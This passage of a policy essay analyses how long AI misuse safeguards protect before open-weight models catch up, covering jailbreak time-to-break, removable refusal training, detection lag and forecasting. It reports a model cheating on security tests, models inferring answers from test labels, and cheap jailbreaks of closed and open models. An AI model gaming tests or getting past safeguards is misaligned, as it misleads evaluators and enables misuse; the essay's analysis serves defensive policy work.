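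The obvious objection to public release is misuse, and the author accepts much of it. Delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is unclear, and beyond that the author thinks delay is more likely to do harm, partly because society would be unprepared for a sudden jump in what the public can do. The author also admits that public release helps competitors speed up their own AI research, and says this is plausibly its biggest drawback.

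The lags in this section last weeks or months, and the author agrees that waiting that long helps against misuse. Defenders can use that time. The author objects that giving access only to selected partners misses most of the benefits of public release. That seems right for public understanding but less so for software repair, because one defender with early access can find a browser flaw, and the fix then protects everyone who installs it.

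The essay is more convincing about what happens inside a company during the wait. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, as saying that a smart misaligned model will do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. Waiting time therefore carries less risk from outside attackers than exposure does, but it carries other risks that a count of days doesn't include.

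OpenAI partly met the essay's condition in its handling of Astra. As well as delaying the release, the company held back a large training run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

### How far to trust the dates

A developer that declares a threshold early makes its own lag look longer. If OpenAI had said nothing about Astra until 1 September, its announcements would have shown a lag of two days instead of 28. Any regulator that ranked companies by the time from declaration to safeguard would reward them for declaring late. Measuring from the first worrying test result would be better, although usually only the developer knows that date. The virology test of o3 was useful because outsiders ran it and published the result.

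Precautionary cases such as Claude Opus 4 need their own category. A lag starts when someone has evidence of an ability, and nobody had established that Opus 4 had the relevant ability. An analyst who entered Opus 4 as a lag of zero and averaged it with a lag of 105 days would get about 53 days, even though the Opus 4 lag may never have begun.

Companies also change their tests. OpenAI has retired the tests it used to identify High cyber ability, because new models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. It replaced two of its tests for Critical biology in 2026. In one of the old tests, some versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test files that exactly one of five answers was correct. OpenAI was working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, so it probably didn't choose them to get a particular result.

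The new pass marks are provisional, and OpenAI based most of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four tests for Critical biology, scoring 0.528 on one that had a pass mark of 0.600. If OpenAI later lowered that mark to 0.500, Astra's existing score would become a pass, and a researcher would have to decide whether to date the evidence from the test or from the change. The best solution is to record the score, the mark and the policy version together.

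System cards change after publication. OpenAI edited the card for GPT-6 Astra on three dates in September, in one case to correct health scores that a faulty test setup had distorted. On 3 August it added results from a new automated attacker to the GPT-5.6 card, which it had published on 9 July. A reader who overlooks the dated note could easily assume that OpenAI had the August results at launch. OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. Anyone who builds a record from system cards should save a copy of each on the day of release.

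### Testing the model and testing the safeguard

A lag has a reliable end date only if somebody has tested the model with its safeguards in place. In 2025 Bowen and colleagues showed that a capability test alone can be misleading. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models would have had the same start date in a record of lags, even though their safeguards were very different.

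Companies differed in which test results they published. Anthropic had published capability results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refuse, but not for the versions with safeguards. Google had published results only for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. OpenAI had published both kinds of results for o1, while DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

The card for GPT-6 Astra is more complete. SecureBio tested biological ability with the classifiers off and then tested refusals on a protected version. However, some of the card's most prominent figures cover only one layer of protection. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI measured this without the classifiers that protect the product. The real product should be harder to break than either percentage suggests. OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on a longer internal report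 about the safeguards, and published only a summary because some details could help attackers.

Outside testers could fill these gaps if they had enough time. Some told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Several testers often share a single connection and soon reach its usage limit. Suppose a safeguard takes a team 40 hours to break on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. A team with 80 hours would find a jailbreak 86% of the time, and a team with 24 hours only 45% of the time. With the 24-hour limit, "no jailbreak found" would appear in system cards about four times as often for the same safeguard. Short capability tests can also lead testers to date a capability too late, which makes the lag look shorter than it is.

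Money is another limit. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that building a harder cyber test responsibly would mean buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. Testers also depend on companies to give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said this forces them to stay on good terms with those companies, which gives them a reason to be cautious about publishing bad results.

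AISI has less to fear from an annoyed developer than a small firm does, but its most recent results cover only capability. On 1 December 2026 it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. For the tests, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had its design reviewed for security and left no deliberate way in. Both models broke into it by themselves. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on.

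These results came 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release and two weeks after OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2. A matching test would give AISI's experts the protected models and time how long they need to get the same help. AISI ran a similar test on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes AISI's work on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. It is unclear whether AISI has published a matching test of either model's safeguards against misuse.

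## Models whose safeguards can be removed

AISI needed OpenAI's help to switch off GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards for its tests, because the model runs on servers that OpenAI controls. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its safeguards without asking the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, safety classifiers and account bans work only while the developer controls access. Refusal training stays in the weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

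The developer of an open model cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded, so a dataset of fix times should record the model's as "never". Recording it as "not yet" would treat it as an ordinary censored observation, in which the fix had not arrived when the data were collected but still could.

The developer of an open model has to do all the work on its safeguards before release. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced that its new model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners. It then released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the policies of OpenAI and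 Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models.

Even after a developer loses control of a model, most people may be unable to run it on their own computers. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so many people will use it through a hosting company, which could add its own filters. An attacker can look for a host without filters or rent the hardware to run the model. Models that can run privately at home take longer to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year.

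### How long a closed model's safeguard matters

Once an open model can do what a closed model does, an attacker can switch to it. The closed model's safeguard may still work perfectly, but it no longer keeps the ability from anyone. Its useful life is therefore limited by the catch-up time, which runs from the closed model's release to the release of an open equivalent:

*time denied = catch-up time − time from release until the safeguard is in use*

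Suppose a closed model gets a sound safeguard two months after release, and an open model with the same ability arrives at month six. The safeguard denies the ability to attackers for four months. If the open model arrives before the safeguard, the time denied is zero.

| Catch-up time | Time denied, safeguard ready at release | Time denied, safeguard two months late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | None |
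| 4 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 4 months |

The same two-month delay leaves four months of protection if open models take six months to catch up, and none if they take two, so developers have less time to add safeguards as open models catch up faster. Jailbreaks reduce the protection further. If a working jailbreak exists 9% of the time, as in the earlier repair example, the four months shrink to about 3.6.

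A poorly protected closed model can end the period just as an open one can, because an attacker who can get the same help from it doesn't need to wait for an open model. FAR.AI's toolkit could find a universal jailbreak for two closed models for less than $300.

In one real case, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai's two-week delay ended around 28 August, about 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived" outside Anthropic's control. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government's CAISI also tested GLM-5.3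 and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Those 143 days are an adaptation buffer in AISI's sense, and whether they were enough depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Shehada and Qian found that Android fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones. At that rate, even if a defender had found a flaw on the first day, many phones would still have been unpatched when the 143 days ended.

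### Why estimates run from two months to seven

Researchers usually estimate the catch-up time by taking an open model's score, finding the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counting the days between the two models. Their estimates differ mainly because they choose different tests, models and dates.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. They used Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method estimates how hard each benchmark is and how steeply scores on it rise with ability, then uses a model's scores to estimate its ability. The cyber version uses about fifteen benchmarks, which Epoch AI says mostly measure how well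 a model can build working attacks.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found a much shorter delay using a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days because no better open model came out before 3 December.

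The right figure for the useful life of a safeguard is 64 days, because anyone who wanted Fable 5.1's general ability without its safeguards had to wait that long, and the wait did not get longer afterwards. The 93-day figure measures how old the best open model's level of ability is today.

Raschka's scores also show how much the wait varies between closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Claude Fable 5 too, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, so the wait for an open equivalent of Fable 5 was at most 148 days. That is more than twice as long as the wait for Fable 5's successor, although the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro could have ended both waits. No open model had matched Fable 5.2, which scored 368, so that wait is a censored observation.

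The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. That figure matters to a company that wants an American supplier, but probably not to an attacker, since four weeks earlier Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Ergo's level.

Open models can be less far behind in cybersecurity than they are overall, although Epoch AI's seven months and Raschka's two or three suggest the opposite. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall but matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on cyber tasks. Z.ai later trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. The cyber delay depends partly on whether an open developer decides to work on cyber skills, which can't be predicted from a general index.

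AISI found two different lags for GLM-5.2 within cybersecurity alone. On 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 hosts, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of cyber skill.

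Other measures show similar delays. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the gap on Epoch AI's general index from January to May. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI also tests models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Source | What it compares | Open models behind by |
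|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
| Edwards and Emberson | General index, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |

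A single benchmark can give a more extreme estimate than any of these. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.6% that OpenAI had published on 9 July for GPT-5.6 with blocking switched off. By that measure, the open model was only about seven weeks behind. However, the two companies may have run the benchmark differently, and scores this high make it hard to distinguish between strong models.

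Some common ways of measuring the gap probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a delay of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Safeguards can also lower a closed model's score. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers get them, including the weaker models that take over some requests. An open model may therefore match the score of the safeguarded product before it matches the capability of the underlying model.

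Counting only models on public sale, as Raschka does, also makes the delay look shorter, because a company may have reached the same score months earlier with a model it kept private. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly, which would make the delay look longer.

### Whether the delay is shrinking

AISI measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports a similar fall on one general index, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months for recent models.

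These trends are poor guides to the next model. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking delay on one Artificial Analysis index and found that the delay would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin gave the date as a warning against relying on a single index, since the average delay across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. When Raschka published on 3 December, the best open model was 93 days behind.

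The delay in months also depends on how fast closed developers progress. Even when open models improve at a steady pace, the delay shrinks if closed developers make little progress for a quarter and can grow if they make a sudden advance. AISI saw one of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and warned that its four-to-seven-month figure could not be used to predict how soon open models would make the same jump.

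### The same model with and without safeguards

FAR.AI uses the term "safety gap" for the difference between what a model will do with its safeguards intact and what it can do once someone removes them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) measured this gap in two open model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, by testing knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber misuse. The gap widened as the models got larger, because larger models had more dangerous capabilities for the safeguards to hold back.

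The models are old, but the measure is still useful if people interpret it carefully. A wide gap means that the safeguards were restricting the model and that an attacker gains a lot by removing them. A gap near zero could mean that the model has no dangerous ability, or that it has a lot and its safeguards never restricted it.

GLM-5.2 seems to have few working safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave the model offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task but did it after a few repeated requests. Removing the safeguards from either model would therefore help an attacker little.

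The two weeks Z.ai spent on GLM-5.3 don't appear to have made much difference. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on the protected Claude models they tested. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but the GLM-5.3 result fits what SaferAI and AISI found with the earlier open models.

Even a good refusal rate is temporary when people can release altered copies of the model. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, reported on 30 September that unrestricted versions of GLM-5.3 were already circulating. If that is right, they appeared within about a month of the model's release. The lag could be as short as a day, because the report gives only a date by which they existed. A researcher could get a better figure by checking the main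 model-sharing sites every day after a release and testing whether each altered copy kept the original's abilities, since a careless alteration can make a model worse at everything.

### Safeguards that might last

One way to make a safeguard harder to remove after release is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. A user who wants to undo this has to teach the model the missing knowledge, whereas undoing refusal training only uncovers an ability the model still has.

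For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. They then tried to put the knowledge back through further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, about as much as two or three thousand books. Safeguards added after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects in the filtered models.

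This result measures time to break by effort, counting training steps instead of expert hours. The improvement is large, and it is a minimum because the researchers stopped at 10,000 steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt or let them search for it. A filter may therefore do little to stop an attacker who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them.

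Filtering is probably harder to apply to cyberattacks. A developer can remove a good deal of specialised virology without making a model worse at most tasks, but the skills for exploiting a software flaw overlap heavily with those for writing and repairing software. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, which also made it more useful to defenders. The experiment also used small models. A much larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge from what remains, and results from a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't show how often that would happen.

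Data filtering has to come before training, so it also changes the mitigation lag. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model can add a classifier to its hosted service within weeks, but it would have to retrain the model for data filtering to have any effect.

### From matching scores to real attacks

There are good reasons to doubt that an open model with the same score is equally useful to a criminal, an assumption behind the catch-up figures. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model reached some correct answers by cheating in tests by the security lab Irregular, although it also succeeded at attacks with several stages in separate tests. A score that includes cheating would date the model's ability too early.

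The AI researcher Nathan Lambert raised a broader objection in October 2026. More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A rush of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes ahead.

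A month with few reported break-ins is weak evidence either way, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not notice a break-in for months. Victims who do notice can rarely tell which model the attacker used, if any. The October disclosures are no better as a measure, because many of them came from people looking for flaws to fix.

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This ability works against a widely used product, and no developer can withdraw it. Lambert points out that a working exploit is not enough to cause harm, because an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

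A model's price can matter as much as its score. AISI estimated that a long attack on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 in model fees with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but someone with $85 could run it about 70 times. An attacker who can try many targets and needs only one success may therefore do better with a cheaper, slightly weaker model.

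The catch-up time on a benchmark underestimates how long criminals will take to use a new ability if they need months to turn a capable model into working operations. It overestimates that time if a cheaper, weaker model is already good enough for what they want to do. Defenders can best use the figure for planning, as a rough estimate of when the ability will be available without safeguards.

### What defenders gain

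Open models also help defenders. An organisation can run one on its own machines without sending confidential code to a supplier, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change. AISI lists these benefits and uses open weights for some of its own safety research. Nobody can suspend a model already on a defender's server in the way Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. Saxe also argues that serious attackers will avoid closed models, where the developer can watch and ban them, and will use altered open ones, so strict limits on closed models would mostly hold back defenders. Saxe wants closed models to be widely available with monitoring, and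 American companies to release more open weights.

The argument is strongest for organisations that can act on what a model finds. A large software company can repair a flaw the day it learns of it, but a hospital running old equipment may have no fix to install. Saxe's point about attackers' preferences also depends on the catch-up time. If the closed models are seven months ahead on the most dangerous tasks, safeguards that drive attackers away from them are useful because those attackers lose valuable capabilities.

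*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) took the catch-up as a reason to stop debating limits on closed models altogether. When it was published on 26 June, the best open model for cyber work was GLM-5.2, which AISI and CAISI both compared to Opus 4.6, a model from before the jump in April. The limits on Mythos were therefore still keeping some capabilities from attackers, and they continued to do so for about two more months.

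## Forecasts and models of the lag

In April 2026 nobody knew how long the limits on Mythos would keep its abilities from attackers. Officials preparing for the next AI model need to estimate that kind of delay in advance. They can ask experts or build a forecasting model from assumptions about testers, attackers and defenders, but neither method has a good record so far.

### What experts expected

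The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article carried by Wish Pittsburgh. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. This estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

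Most participants expected no model to do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, two to four months after the survey. A company that had timed its biological safeguards by the median forecast would have introduced them more than five years late.

According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers compared models with teams of virologists only after seeing the forecasts. The forecasters therefore probably had to guess both how well the virologists would do and how fast AI would improve, which partly excuses their errors.

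In a later study, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial by the non-profit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed, and the other had only the internet.

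| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. But the true success rate with AI was probably no higher than about 13%, the top of the 95% range, and even the superforecasters had predicted a higher rate.

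Experts expected models to pass a demanding test years later than they did, and to be more useful in a real laboratory than they were. These errors affect when a mitigation lag starts. OpenAI's biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 came a few months late if the lag starts at o3's test result, but early if it starts when a model is proven to help novices in a laboratory, because this trial did not show such help.

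After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That is a very slow rise given how much models have improved. Parry and colleagues point out that AI benchmark scores have exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

### What a late safeguard costs

In the institute's 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept the weights of leading models private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and major economies required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

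The two figures give a rough estimate of how much risk a delay adds. If the risk were spread evenly over the year, each month without the measures would add about 0.07 percentage points, and a three-month delay would raise the year's risk from 0.4% to about 0.6%. This increase doesn't measure the effect of a late safety classifier alone, because DNA screening may account for much of the benefit. The estimate also depends on model weights staying private, but companies have continued to release the weights of very capable models.

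Clymer and colleagues start from red-team results instead. Their model estimates how much longer safeguards would make a novice's project:

*time needed with safeguards = time needed without them + time spent getting past them*

Suppose a novice using an unprotected model has a 10% chance of success after 180 requests. At three requests a day, that takes 60 days. If getting each request past the safeguards takes another half a day, reaching the same 10% chance takes 150 days. If the novice can find a universal jailbreak in five days and use it for every request, it takes 65 days.

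The developer then estimates how many people would persist for 150 days but not for 65, and how many would try at all. Those numbers still come from expert judgement. The method's advantage is that the developer can measure one important input, the time spent getting past safeguards, and update the risk estimate when a red team finds a faster route.

### Noticing a dangerous ability late

Mitigation lag starts with the first evidence of an ability, so it excludes the detection lag, the time from when a model crosses a capability threshold to the first test that shows it. Nobody can observe the crossing itself, so researchers have turned to simulation.

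Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place all dangerous abilities on a single scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. Testers report the highest level at which a model passes a test. Tests can miss an ability but never find one that isn't there. If the tests are equally sensitive everywhere above the threshold, then:

*chance that testers have noticed = 1 − e^(−k × d)*

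Here d is how far the ability has risen past the threshold, and k is the sensitivity of the tests. The published results imply a k of about 2 for the strong tests in the simulation and 0.5 for the weak ones. Once a model is one step past the threshold, the strong tests have an 86% chance of having caught it, and the weak tests have a 39% chance.

The researchers then let the ability rise by one step per period. In some runs, the tests became very insensitive above level 6, as they might if testers had no money to build harder ones.

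| Simulated tests | Average detection lag, if noticed | Chance of never noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 0.5 periods | Close to zero |
| Weak throughout | 1.5 periods | Just under 10% |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | Just under 0.5 periods | About 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | 1.27 periods | 40% |

The average lag for weak tests fell from 1.5 periods to 1.27 when the testing got worse, because Bova and colleagues average only the cases that testers noticed, and poor tests miss many of the late ones. A detection lag should therefore always be reported with the share of crossings that testers missed. Leaving unbroken safeguards out of a median causes the same error.

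Uneven progress makes detection harder to plan. With the weak tests, a model that stops just past the threshold, at 5.2, has only about a 10% chance of being caught. A model that jumps from below the threshold to level 7 has a 63% chance of being caught immediately. Its detection lag may therefore be zero, but it is already two levels into the dangerous range. Testers who expect slow progress may also have no suitable tests ready for such a jump.

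Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests slightly above the current level and tests for much more severe abilities. Testing only for severe abilities gives no warning as models approach the threshold, while testing only near the current level leaves testers unprepared for a jump in ability. Starting late also costs more, because testers have to build the same tests in less time and with less knowledge of the trend.

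These simulated periods have no fixed length in months. The researchers could not work out the sensitivity of real tests from published evaluations, so the model is useful for comparing test plans but can't predict a date.

A later simulation adds real data on costs. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, assumes that the length of task a model can complete doubles about every seven months, and finds that a task twice as long costs about twice as much to run. On those assumptions, testers must double their budget about every seven months to keep up with the best models. When money runs short, the simulated testers drop the hardest tasks first.

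The effect of removing the hard tasks depends on how testers turn results into a verdict. If they add up points for the tasks solved, a dangerous model loses the points it would have earned on the hard tasks, so testers detect the danger later and may never detect it. If they instead fit a curve to how success falls as tasks get longer, they can estimate the model's limit even without the longest tasks, and the extra lag disappears in the simulation. Fitting a curve takes almost no extra work, but the simulation's design partly guarantees this result, because the simulated models follow the same type of curve that the testers fit. A real model that is good at short tasks might be unexpectedly bad or good at long ones.

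Once testers have noticed an ability, the developer still needs time to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares that response time with the interval between important capability changes, and warns that a response time longer than the interval does not by itself mean that safeguards are falling further behind. Suppose a worrying new ability appears every two months and each takes three months to address. If separate teams work in parallel, one or two abilities are always waiting for a safeguard, but the number doesn't grow. If a single team handles them one at a time, it finishes four of the six that appear each year, so the backlog grows by two a year. Existing safeguards may also cover some new abilities, as OpenAI judged when it released GPT-6 Sol with the safeguards from GPT-5.6.

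### Estimating the adaptation buffer

Even a late safeguard can leave defenders time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that trying to permanently stop a given level of AI capability from spreading would be ineffective and oppressive. She argues that society should instead use the adaptation buffer, the time before a foreseen capability becomes widely available, to improve its defences, for example by securing power grids or stockpiling protective equipment.

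The length of the buffer is:

*buffer = date attackers can use the ability − date defenders first expect it*

Suppose defenders foresee an ability two months before a closed model has it. An open model catches up five months after the closed model's release, and criminals need three more months to build the ability into their operations, so the buffer is ten months. If someone publishes a lasting jailbreak of the closed model one month after release, attackers no longer have to wait for the open model, and the buffer shrinks to six months.

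Toner suggests lengthening the buffer from both ends by delaying open releases for a limited time and forecasting specific abilities earlier. A forecast that is too late can do more harm than one that is too early. Toner thought that the buffer for helping novices with known pathogens had already begun, yet the Active Site trial found no measurable benefit from mid-2025 models. If that warning was early, defenders had more time than they expected, whereas relying on the experts who said "after 2030" might have left them with none.

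Much of the information needed to estimate a buffer is missing. Even the measured gap between open and closed models depends on the index used. Raschka put the best open model 93 days behind on a general index on 3 December, while Lee and Barry found a gap of six to seven months on a cyber index. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) asks anyone who claims that restricting a model buys time to name the groups affected and the substitutes each could use. It also asks for estimates of how much the model would add to each group's abilities, and of which protections defenders could install by what date. A single figure for everyone would hide differences between groups. A state's hackers may already have an adequate substitute, so their buffer could be zero while a lone criminal's is a year.

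Defenders also may not make full use of the time they have. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that Mythos and similar models have helped defenders find flaws faster but not fix them faster. Lambert is more hopeful, taking reports of overstretched security teams in October as a sign that the system was working. Both could be right if defenders are working harder while the list of known flaws grows even faster. For planning, the total length of the buffer matters less than how much of it is left after repairs.

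Some events could end a buffer with almost no warning. Toner mentions that someone could find a technique that makes already released models much better at hacking. An estimate based on release dates would miss this because the new ability wouldn't require a new model.

### Extending the forty-fold rise

AISI measured a forty-fold rise in time to break, from 10 minutes to seven hours, between two models released six months apart. Two measurements are too few to forecast how time to break will change, because many different curves fit both, including all three in this table.

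| Assumption | Six months after the second model | A year after the second model |
|---|---|---|
| One improvement, then no change | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| The same number of hours added every six months | 14 hours | 21 hours |
| Forty times longer every six months | 280 hours | 11,200 hours |

The data give no reason to prefer one row to another. More measurements would help only if time were driving the change, and AISI's results suggest that developers' investment is driving it instead. A curve based on release dates would have predicted that an attacker with little money could not break any leading model of July 2026, yet FAR.AI's toolkit could break Grok 4.5 for about $58. A forecaster would learn more from how many people a developer has working on safeguards and how many harmless requests it is willing to block.

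Attackers are also automating the search for jailbreaks, and expert hours become a poor measure of effort once software does most of the searching. A jailbreak that requires two hours of an expert's attention and $5,000 of computing takes little expert time but is too expensive for some attackers, so a forecast should cover both hours and dollars.

### Writing a question that can be scored

A forecast is useful as evidence only if people can later agree on whether it came true. SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to develop "Mythos-class" models within six to 12 months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 arrived less than five months after Mythos Preview. The forecast may have been too slow, but this release may also be irrelevant to it, because the forecast was about many companies and no test defines the class.

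Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have a similar problem. *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* concerned ASL-3, a danger level in Anthropic's safety policy, and a trader had to ask what the question meant. The person who wrote it, who had reserved the right to change the details, replied that any release of an ASL-3 model would count. That reply didn't settle the case of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model had reached that level, so a trader could reasonably have argued for either "yes" or "no".

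The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government issued the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline. The order did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the model. The institute was right to keep to its rule, but a second question about restrictions within 30 days of release would have covered the order.

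A forecasting question about safeguards can be scored only if it specifies at least the model, the kind of harm, its severity, the attacker's budget and who decides the answer. The table gives these details for Heron 3, a successor to the invented models described earlier.

| Detail | What the question specifies |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 3 as ordinary customers get it, including any updates |
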